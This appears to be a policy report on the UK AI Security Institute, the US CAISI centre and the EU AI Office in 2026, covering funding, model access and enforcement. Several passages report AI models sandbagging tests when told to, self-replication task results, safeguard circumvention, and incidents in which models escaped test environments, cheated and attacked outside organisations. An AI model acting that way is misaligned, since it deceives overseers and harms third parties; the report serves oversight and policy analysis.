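This is substantial uplift, and even the low end of the interval would be worrying. But the participants only wrote instructions and did not carry them out. AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some instructions written by models alone were feasible, but this doesn't show that a beginner could follow them. The models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to put them together in the right order.

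AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, but some safeguards were much harder to get round than others. For one kind of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. A comparison of two models can't establish a trend, but it does show that developers can make attacks much harder.

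The self-replication tasks test skills that a model would need to copy itself to other computers. The rise from 5% to 60% was measured on simplified versions of the problem, and AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Some models could deliberately do badly on a test when told to. AISI had no evidence at that time of models doing so without being told to, but such evidence is hard to get because a model that hides an ability well looks the same as one that lacks it.

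The report's one large drawback is that AISI does not name the models behind most of its results or release its most sensitive tasks. Outsiders therefore can't check the figures or use them to choose between products, and have to trust the institute to an unusual degree. There are good reasons to withhold this information, since published tasks could help criminals or leak into training data, and companies might share less if AISI ranked them in public.

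### How far behind the open models are

Using outside data, AISI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to eight months behind the best closed models, a smaller gap than two years earlier. A later estimate for hacking tasks alone is four to seven months.

This gap matters for policy because a developer can keep safeguards on a closed model, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove them. If a closed model can carry out a dangerous attack today, the estimate implies that an open model without safeguards will be able to do the same within about six months. Testing closed models therefore gives network defenders early warning.

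The size of the gap in ability depends on how quickly models improve. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model that is t months behind can handle tasks 2^(−t/4.7) times as long as the leader's. An open model could then manage attacks about 55% as long as the best closed model's if it is 4 months behind, and about 36% as long if it is 7 months behind. This rough calculation assumes that open models improve at the same rate as closed ones, but it suggests that a ban on sharing one company's model would give defenders months rather than years.

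### Seventeen days without access

No British law requires companies to give AISI access to their models. DSIT reports access agreements with the major developers, but it became clear in September 2026 that those agreements guaranteed little.

Early that month, before the US government's role became public, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, then asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, about it in Parliament (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). By late September, Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*).

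On 24 September, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and also justified the request by saying that these were "American companies". Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1, but only to a group of US organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

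The security argument has some merit. A spy or thief could do serious harm with a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and every additional organisation with access adds some risk of a leak. But AISI had handled the first Mythos in April, and Britain is one of the US's closest intelligence partners. The same flaws exist in the software used by British hospitals and banks, whose defenders would benefit just as much from an early warning.

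On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. The loss of access is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between these two newspaper reports, but Anthropic had been holding models back for longer. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as giving developers permission to share models, which they can still choose not to do. AISI had also paused its riskiest hacking tests for part of the same period after its own security incident.

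Seventeen days is long compared with a launch, though short compared with the time it takes to develop a model. AISI's findings on Mythos came out six days after the announcement. A delay of two or three weeks could let a model reach British users before AISI has examined it, and testers could then describe any problems they found but would be too late to prevent them.

Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. AISI would then no longer depend, in ordinary times, on the goodwill of companies that want British customers. This law would have been less useful in September, because a company facing a contrary request from Washington could have delayed its British launch. It might also not cover a model shared only with selected American organisations. Stan notes that earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any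 foreign national. British law can't override such an order, so secure access would also require an agreement between the two governments.

### What AISI should become

The loss of access strengthened the case for giving AISI other work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should support a British market in AI assurance, meaning independent checks that an AI system is safe and works as its maker promises. A hospital might buy such a check before letting a model summarise patients' records.

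Under this plan, Inspect would become the standard testing tool, which would make it cheaper to start a testing firm. AISI would help define what assurance firms must be able to do, especially for power stations and other critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify the firms that qualify. Their first work would come from government contracts. Much of the testing would be of products already on sale, so it would be harder for a decision in Washington to stop it.

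The government already wants this market to grow and has an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite official figures of 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year for the industry today. The government's 2025 roadmap suggested that the right policies could raise that to nearly £20 billion a year. These figures must use a very broad definition of the industry, because the whole world had only about 620 technical AI safety researchers by the count given earlier. A large assurance industry could therefore employ thousands of people to check accuracy, privacy and compliance while adding few who can test whether a model would help to make a weapon.

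Private assurance also revives an old auditing problem, because the company under examination usually pays the examiner. Certification helps by setting a minimum standard, but a company can still choose the most lenient certified firm. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the plan would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. AISI has little more than 100 technical staff, so a serious effort on assurance would probably mean fewer tests of new models.

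They also want AISI to lead research in neglected areas, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. This seems a better fit because it uses skills AISI already has, and Britain may find it easier than the US or China to act as a neutral mediator on technical questions.

A committee of MPs preparing a report on AI, business and the future of the workforce asked in July 2026 to meet AISI. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, the committee complained that nobody had confirmed the request until September, and that AISI had then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. The scheduling dispute is minor in itself, but AISI publishes only part of its evidence, and questions from MPs are one of the few outside checks on its work.

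Calls for regulation make AISI's position harder. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, the journalist Ros Taylor (2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path and asks whether it is still fit for purpose. AISI gets its access by being a useful and discreet partner to the companies. If it became a regulator, or if the companies expected its findings to lead to penalties, they would have less reason to cooperate voluntarily, and AISI would need legal powers it now lacks.

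Ministers have started to argue that testing alone is not enough. The October budget package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, nearly as much as the extra money for AISI. On 30 November Burnham went further and set out four principles before a committee of senior MPs. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives them in full. Under these principles, humans should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should verify that companies are managing the risks. The benefits of AI should go to people who will use it well.

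Burnham had received a letter from AISI the day before. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They did not know how far it would go, or whether AI might eventually improve itself without human involvement. They concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but called this conclusion highly uncertain.

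The letter makes a forecast, whereas the Trends Report came with a warning not to read it as one. The forecast deserves attention because it comes from people who have tested dozens of models, but it is a judgement, not a measurement. In support, Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The rise may be real, though some of it could come from victims getting better at recognising and reporting such attacks. The statistic also concerns criminals' use of AI, so it is weak evidence about whether companies are losing control of their research.

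Pre-deployment tests are poorly suited to that second danger. If a company uses a powerful model to design the next one, the risk arises inside the company, perhaps months before AISI receives a version to test. Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work within the AI companies, where they could observe the research as it happens. His principles are an opening proposal for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, and do not yet oblige any company to let the experts in.

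## The US government's testing centre

AISI's American counterpart is a small centre inside NIST, part of the US Commerce Department. Like AISI, it is not a regulator and depends on voluntary agreements with AI companies. It has much less money than AISI, and in 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing its results.

### Three names

The Biden administration set up the centre in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing and on transparency reports, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026).

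In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its official duties include managing the agreements with companies, testing foreign and American models, and coordinating other federal agencies on AI risks. NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal describe its purpose partly in commercial terms. Their *NIST Budget Update* (2026) lists faster innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI before tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats and the analysis of Chinese models. Two people familiar with the centre said it had carried on testing and research much as it did under Biden, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026).

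The centre received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026. President Trump had ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports. NIST's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. The centre's new name seems to reflect this change of vocabulary, and there is no sign that its testing duties changed with it. Whom its staff report to did change at about the same time.

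### What the centre has to spend

Congress set the centre's funding for the 2026 fiscal year (October 2025 to September 2026) in a compromise spending deal that passed in January 2026. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the deal as requiring NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science, of which "up to" $10 million is for the centre. NIST could therefore give the centre less than $10 million under these terms. NIST received $1.85 billion in total, so the centre's share was at most about 0.5%.

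The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computer systems. Spread over two years, the loan adds $5 million a year and brings the total for 2026 to about $15 million. The loan is weaker funding than an appropriation because it runs out after the second year, and any part the centre must repay will come out of a later budget. Gates and Szakal use a slightly higher starting figure for the centre than Congress did, $11.0 million without the loan.

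The centre probably spends most of this money on staff. Assuming a specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 33 specialists and leave almost nothing for computing. The computing for the 3,900-run hacking evaluation described earlier would take only 0.4% of the budget. The centre could pay for many such tests if it had enough staff to design them and read the transcripts.

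### How large the gap with Britain is

Britain's AISI has almost six times as much funding as the American centre, according to Transformer, and about eight times the budget, according to the Associated Press. The figures differ mainly in whether they count the loan.

AISI's 2025–26 allocation of about $89 million is 8.9 times the $10 million from Congress, or 5.9 times the $15 million total that includes this year's half of the loan. The Associated Press may instead have used AISI's newer plans, which average about $80 million a year, or eight times $10 million. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo with budget figures from mid-2025, gives a third figure, "roughly one-tenth", which could be the same comparison rounded more loosely.

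All three ratios leave out NIST's other $45 million or so for AI research and measurement. Some of that work resembles what AISI does, and some of it, such as writing technical standards, does not. If all of it counted, the American total would be about $60 million, and Britain's would be only 1.5 times as large. The narrower comparison is the better guide to spending on testing the most advanced models, since that testing is the centre's job and not the rest of NIST's. But a reader who saw only that comparison could wrongly conclude that the US government spends almost nothing on AI measurement.

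AISI's lead over the centre is smaller in staff than in money. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many people, so with the loan included it has up to twice as much to spend per person. The funding gap could soon widen again. If Britain spreads its additional £120 million over four years, AISI will have about $121 million a year, 12 times what Congress now gives the centre.

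### From April to November 2026

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. It is hard to find technical experts on advanced AI who have never worked for a company that builds it, so even an unwritten rule against former Anthropic staff would exclude many of the best candidates.

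In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

The government's restrictions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 that summer showed how little influence the centre had. Its parent department, Commerce, imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models, and the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline. The centre's new head, Chris Fall, received a briefing on what the model could do and later held technical meetings with the company. But the decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Transformer, the test results had little effect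 on the decision.

Some of this account relies on unnamed sources. Transformer favours a stronger centre and gets most of its money from the safety funder Coefficient Giving. Still, the outline is believable because no official has pointed to a decision that the centre's results changed.

By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and OpenAI had called for more money and support for the centre. Fall resigned after a few months in the post. The head of NIST, an agency about a hundred times the size of the centre, is now also acting director.

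The White House meanwhile worked on voluntary standards for AI models, in which the centre was reportedly to play a "crucial" role. The administration has not published the testing framework it drew up in August, so outsiders can't check which tests it includes or what the centre is supposed to do. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance, which a testing centre would be well suited to do.

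By early November, officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it referred instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to coordinate federal AI policy, and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. If the force coordinates the agencies, it may take over one of the centre's duties.

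### Two readings of the White House's role

Critics of the arrangement fear that political staff could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The findings are about hacking and biological weapons, so the public can't easily check them by running its own tests. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in such a role. An informal arrangement also leaves few records, so Congress would find it hard to establish later whether someone had changed a result.

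Others think that the centre could gain from being closer to the president. It had little part in the summer's decisions because the president was listening to more powerful people, and staff who report to the White House may at least be heard. They may also get more money, though there is less reason to expect this. The administration had already proposed a large increase for the centre by June, before anyone reported the new arrangement, and Congress decides the centre's budget in any case.

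Both readings tend to overstate how independent the centre was before. Its staff still reported only through NIST and the Commerce Department when the White House dismissed a director in April and the administration halted publication in June, so the formal chain of command gave them little protection.

Direct access to the president is not necessarily a threat, either. The Federation of American Scientists' memo, written by a fellow in one of the federation's programmes, proposes much more of it. Under the proposed law, the centre's director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, with authority to send urgent warnings and call emergency meetings. But the memo also proposes yearly reports to Congress and a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. An informal link to the White House has none of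 those checks, so the critics' reading is the more convincing of the two, at least until the centre publishes again.

### Proposals for a larger centre

Congress funds US agencies in two steps. An authorisation gives a programme a legal basis and usually a suggested budget, while an appropriation provides the money. Most proposals for the centre concern authorisation.

| Proposal | Money for the centre | What it would pay for |
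|---|---|---|
| House Science Committee's bill | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Roughly the present work, with a basis in law |
| President's budget request | $28 million in 2027 | More tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and of Chinese models |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | A centre outside NIST with a role in overseeing audits |
| Federation of American Scientists' plan | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80–150 technical staff, a secure computing site and emergency warnings |

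The House Science Committee unanimously approved the smallest of these in late June. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called its $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise that to $100 million, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports. He conceded that nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

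The $20 million is a poor guide to what the bill's supporters want. According to Transformer, a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, expects that sum to let the centre do what it does now "a little bit better, and a little bit more". The bill's main benefit would be to write the centre into law, making it harder for a later administration to abolish and perhaps easier to recruit for. The bill would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, and would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, bringing back the initials CAISI.

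The president's request would give the centre more than the committee's bill, raising its funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. But it would also cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, a loss almost seven times the centre's gain. That could hurt the centre too, since it depends on NIST for buildings, administration and expertise in measurement, and NIST's scientists would have fewer resources to study basic questions about the validity of AI tests.

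Obernolte drafted the Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would take the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license the private auditors that the most advanced AI companies would have to hire. Licensing requires lawyers and inspectors as well as testers, so much of the $100 million might not go to measurement. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and most Democrats found that part too broad. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre out of the Commerce Department entirely, to the Department of Energy, War or State. The Department of Energy already has supercomputers and people used to handling nuclear secrets. The Commerce Department exists to promote growth, which can conflict with warning people about a profitable product.

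Only the Federation of American Scientists' plan explains in detail why the money is needed. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. The plan therefore includes a computing site with no connection to outside networks, secure enough to resist a foreign government's spies. The site would be small, with 128 to 512 specialised chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one large model in 2024. The author argues that no existing data centre or AI company is secure enough, so security accounts for much of the difficulty. Less sensitive tests could run on the Department of Energy's machines.

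Between 40% and 60% of the staff would do technical research, including evaluations and interpretability, and another 25% to 35% would work on security and misuse. Including set-up costs, the first five years would cost about $490 million to $1.05 billion. Five years at the $100 million in Obernolte's amendment would total $500 million, near the bottom of that range, while the committee's bill would provide only $100 million. The plan aimed for full capacity by early 2027, which isn't possible with the present budget.

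Twenty-six organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked House appropriators in April to go above both the $55 million and the $10 million. The signatories, which included universities, safety groups and software companies, did not specify an amount.

### Where the money stands in December 2026

By early December, neither the committee's bill nor the Great American AI Act appears to have reached a vote in the full House. In February, two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced a separate bill on AI standards, *S. 3952* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which went to the Senate Commerce Committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a September committee vote on another large AI bill. After an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, he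 also wanted the bill to cover the containment of models.

Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then control the House. The change won't necessarily hurt the committee's bill, since both parties voted for it, and it may help Trahan, who will be in the majority.

The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October without a full budget for NIST. The House Appropriations Committee had approved its version on 13 May in a party-line vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026). That version would give NIST about $1.03 billion, not counting local projects chosen by members of Congress. On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a version with $1.1 billion for NIST. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists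 AI among the fields the money should support but gives no separate amount for the centre.

A stopgap law funds the government at existing levels until 11 December. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the most likely next step is another stopgap, lasting until February or March. The White House suggested 31 March and sent Congress a list of items to attach, including missile defence and firefighting. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step on 3 December towards combining a stopgap with the annual defence policy bill.

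If a stopgap runs to the end of March with no exception for the centre, the centre will have about $5 million from Congress for half the year, plus whatever remains of the loan. Congress could still approve a larger budget in the spring, but the centre would have only six months to spend it. That is a short time to recruit specialists, and few people would leave an AI company for a job whose funding might disappear in September.

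### Money, authority or independence

More money would have made little difference to the centre's worst problems in 2026. It wouldn't have kept Burns in his job, and the assessments that the administration held back had already been paid for. Money matters more for what the centre could do in future, such as running long tests on several models at once or holding weights securely. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none from the American centre. That fits with a shortage of staff, but it isn't strong evidence, because the centre may have reported its findings privately and the companies choose what to list.

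Legal authority also matters less than it first appears. No company has to give the centre a model, and no official has to listen to its advice. But AISI cannot compel companies either, and it has more influence. It works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The US government had plenty of authority in the summer of 2026, when it used export controls to take a leading model off the market, but the people who knew most about that model had little say.

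The centre's lack of authority would become its main limit if companies started to refuse tests. A company under commercial pressure might refuse just when a model looked dangerous, so there is a good case for a law requiring access even if the present agreements are working. Such a law would do less good if the test results stayed secret or reached only officials who wanted a particular answer.

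The centre's main limit at present is its lack of independence, especially its lack of freedom to publish. Without published reports, Congress can't tell whether the centre's work is good enough to justify $100 million, other governments can't check their results against it, and companies have less reason to worry about what it finds. Some secrecy is reasonable, but AISI publishes its main results without revealing sensitive details.

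Independence may also be the cheapest of the three to improve. Congress set the centre's $10 million in the statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, and the law directs agencies to follow that statement's instructions. Congress could use the 2027 statement to require a public summary of each assessment within a fixed time, with sensitive details removed. The administration might delay or cut the summaries, but would then have to defend doing so to the committees that control NIST's budget.

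## The EU AI Office and other national institutes

The European Union has the legal authority that the British and American centres lack. Its AI Office opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to test these models, restrict their sale and fine the companies behind them. It is much less clear that the Commission has enough staff and good enough tests to use these powers well.

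### What the Commission can demand

Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

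*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) summarises the Commission's powers under three articles of the EU AI Act. The Commission can demand documents (Article 91), run its own evaluation of a model (Article 92), and ask the company to correct a problem or restrict the model's availability (Article 93).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the details of Article 92. The European Commission can request a model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company may not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation. This rule presumably lets the Commission ask for a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, which AISI can get only if the developer agrees. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record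 the tests, which helps keep the test questions out of training data.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation for it. It must first consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with an AI company, and whether they have had a contract with one in the past 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically rule an expert out. A stricter rule would probably exclude many of the most experienced people, since they gained their experience by testing models for the companies.

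The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% figure applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. For OpenAI, which had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $392 million, roughly four days of the company's costs that year. Losing access to the European market could hurt a company much more.

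Fining a company also takes time, because the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, as long as it has initial evidence of an infringement and of a risk of serious damage. Good tests would matter most in that situation, because officials would have to decide quickly and might later have to defend the decision in court.

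### Who would do the testing

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on its compliance team, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Other counts differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

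Virkkunen's answer implies that the safety unit has at least 21 technical staff and probably no more than about 40, while AISI has over 100. The AI Office also has to supervise companies, which AISI does not, so the gap in staff time available for testing is probably wider than the gap in staff numbers.

The EU AI Office has been slow to fill its senior posts. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, it had attracted some strong researchers, including one from AISI, but it had no head of AI safety until December 2025 (Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). It still had no lead scientific adviser then, though Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, had taken that post by the time enforcement began.

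The European Commission hopes to hire about 40 more people for enforcement in 2027, if the EU budget allows. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) covers lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists, so only some of the 40 would test models. Candidates must be EU citizens and know two EU languages. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. These conditions exclude most British and American evaluators and may not appeal to a European with an offer from an AI company.

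### What the contractors will build

The office is paying outside organisations to fill part of the gap. It divided the work into six lots worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each cover one risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks (effects on society). The sixth covers software and cloud computing for testing AI agents. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, lists budgets of €2 million for cyberattacks and €1.8 million each for CBRN and loss of control, which leaves about €3.5 million for the other three lots.

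The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice describes similar tasks for the five risk contracts. For each contract, the contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause the harm it covers and what level of ability would be worrying. The contractor then builds new tests that stay private to the Commission, adds suitable public ones, and writes a standard procedure for using them. The AI Office can also order harder work, such as red-teaming or uplift studies.

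The safety research group FAR.AI leads the winning CBRN team, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. The three-year project began to take shape only six months before the Commission gained its powers.

If every contract lasts three years, the total is about €3 million a year. AISI's one-year budget of £66 million is not directly comparable because it also pays for its own staff, but the European contracts are clearly small. The cyberattack contract is worth about €670,000 a year, which would cover either the computing for at least 17 hacking evaluations like the 3,900-run one described earlier or two or three specialists, but not both.

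Some contractors have other interests in the AI Act. Technopolis Group, which won the sociotechnical contract, had earlier helped the office prepare its code of practice. SaferAI helped organise a public letter urging the Commission to use its new powers early. Neither role gives a contractor an obvious reason to favour an AI company, but an organisation that campaigns for enforcement may be quicker to conclude that it is needed.

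### Outside testing under the code of practice

Companies have to do most of the testing themselves. The AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while X has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed, but the law still applies to it.

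The code also asks companies to have independent outside evaluators test their models, with two main exceptions. A company can skip this if its model is no riskier than one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

The second exception makes it important to define "qualified". Companies can plausibly say that nobody meets the standard if it is too high, or hire someone undemanding if it is too low. The AI Office is therefore developing a scoring system for evaluators' skill and independence. It discussed a draft with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would need to understand the particular risk and be free from the company's financial, managerial and operational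 influence. Financial independence will be the hardest part to define, because a company normally pays its own evaluator.

The office is also considering evaluators who work inside a company for long periods with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 asks whether these evaluators should see models that only the company's staff use, how long a company could delay publication, and whether readers would learn what it had removed. Hungary has gone further and proposed putting the EU's own safety teams inside the companies.

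Martino Lena argues that access alone won't be enough, because companies still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes publicly classifying these choices without telling companies which ones to make. AISI's hacking results support her point, since the token budget alone can determine whether a model appears able to complete an attack. The Commission could already ask for token budgets and numbers of attempts under its power to request documents.

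### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first big cases concern tests that went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Stan, the models were trying to cheat on the test. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

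Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Citing a Euronews article, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said that the first requests went to makers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents.

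On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson, who confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The reported plan for formal proceedings comes from unnamed sources and could still change.

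Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as the first test of the new rules. The main legal question is whether the rules apply at all. The Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers conclude they fall outside the Act.

The Commission can reasonably reply that the same Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from the development of their most advanced models, as well as from their sale and use. The duty to address development risks would mean little if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

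The exemption also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but it seems to have been written for deliberate trials with real users, whereas these companies meant to keep their models contained. The Commission's case would be stronger if one of the models was already on sale in Europe at the time. The timing of OpenAI's incident may also complicate the case, because it happened before the Commission could impose fines, although the underlying duties had applied since August 2025.

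If the companies win, the Commission can still test released models, but it will have little say over experiments inside the laboratories, where AISI's directors fear control could be lost first. If the Commission wins, companies will have a stronger reason to contain their tests properly, but they may also have a reason to run fewer dangerous tests or not disclose accidents. Both incidents became public because the companies disclosed them, so a penalty that made no allowance for disclosure could leave regulators knowing less.

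Politics may matter as much as the law. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes the opposite complaint within the EU, that the Commission enforces the AI Act too slowly and with too few resources.

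### The international network and its joint tests

The AI Office also represents the EU in NAAIMES, a network of national testing bodies. The network began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took its present name in December 2025, replacing "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science".

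Members have run several joint tests, mainly to find out whether different countries get comparable results when they test the same model. Singapore led one in early 2025, in which participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated over 6,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, or to get round the models' safeguards. A language model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked them.

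The strength of the safeguards varied between languages and types of harm. The reliability of the language model's grades also varied, which makes the differences in safeguards harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers 90% of the time in two languages, but the grader wrongly rejects 2% of the acceptable answers in one and 10% in the other. The measured rates would be about 88% and 81%, even though the model performs equally well in both. Human graders are therefore necessary, at least until someone has checked the automatic grader in each language.

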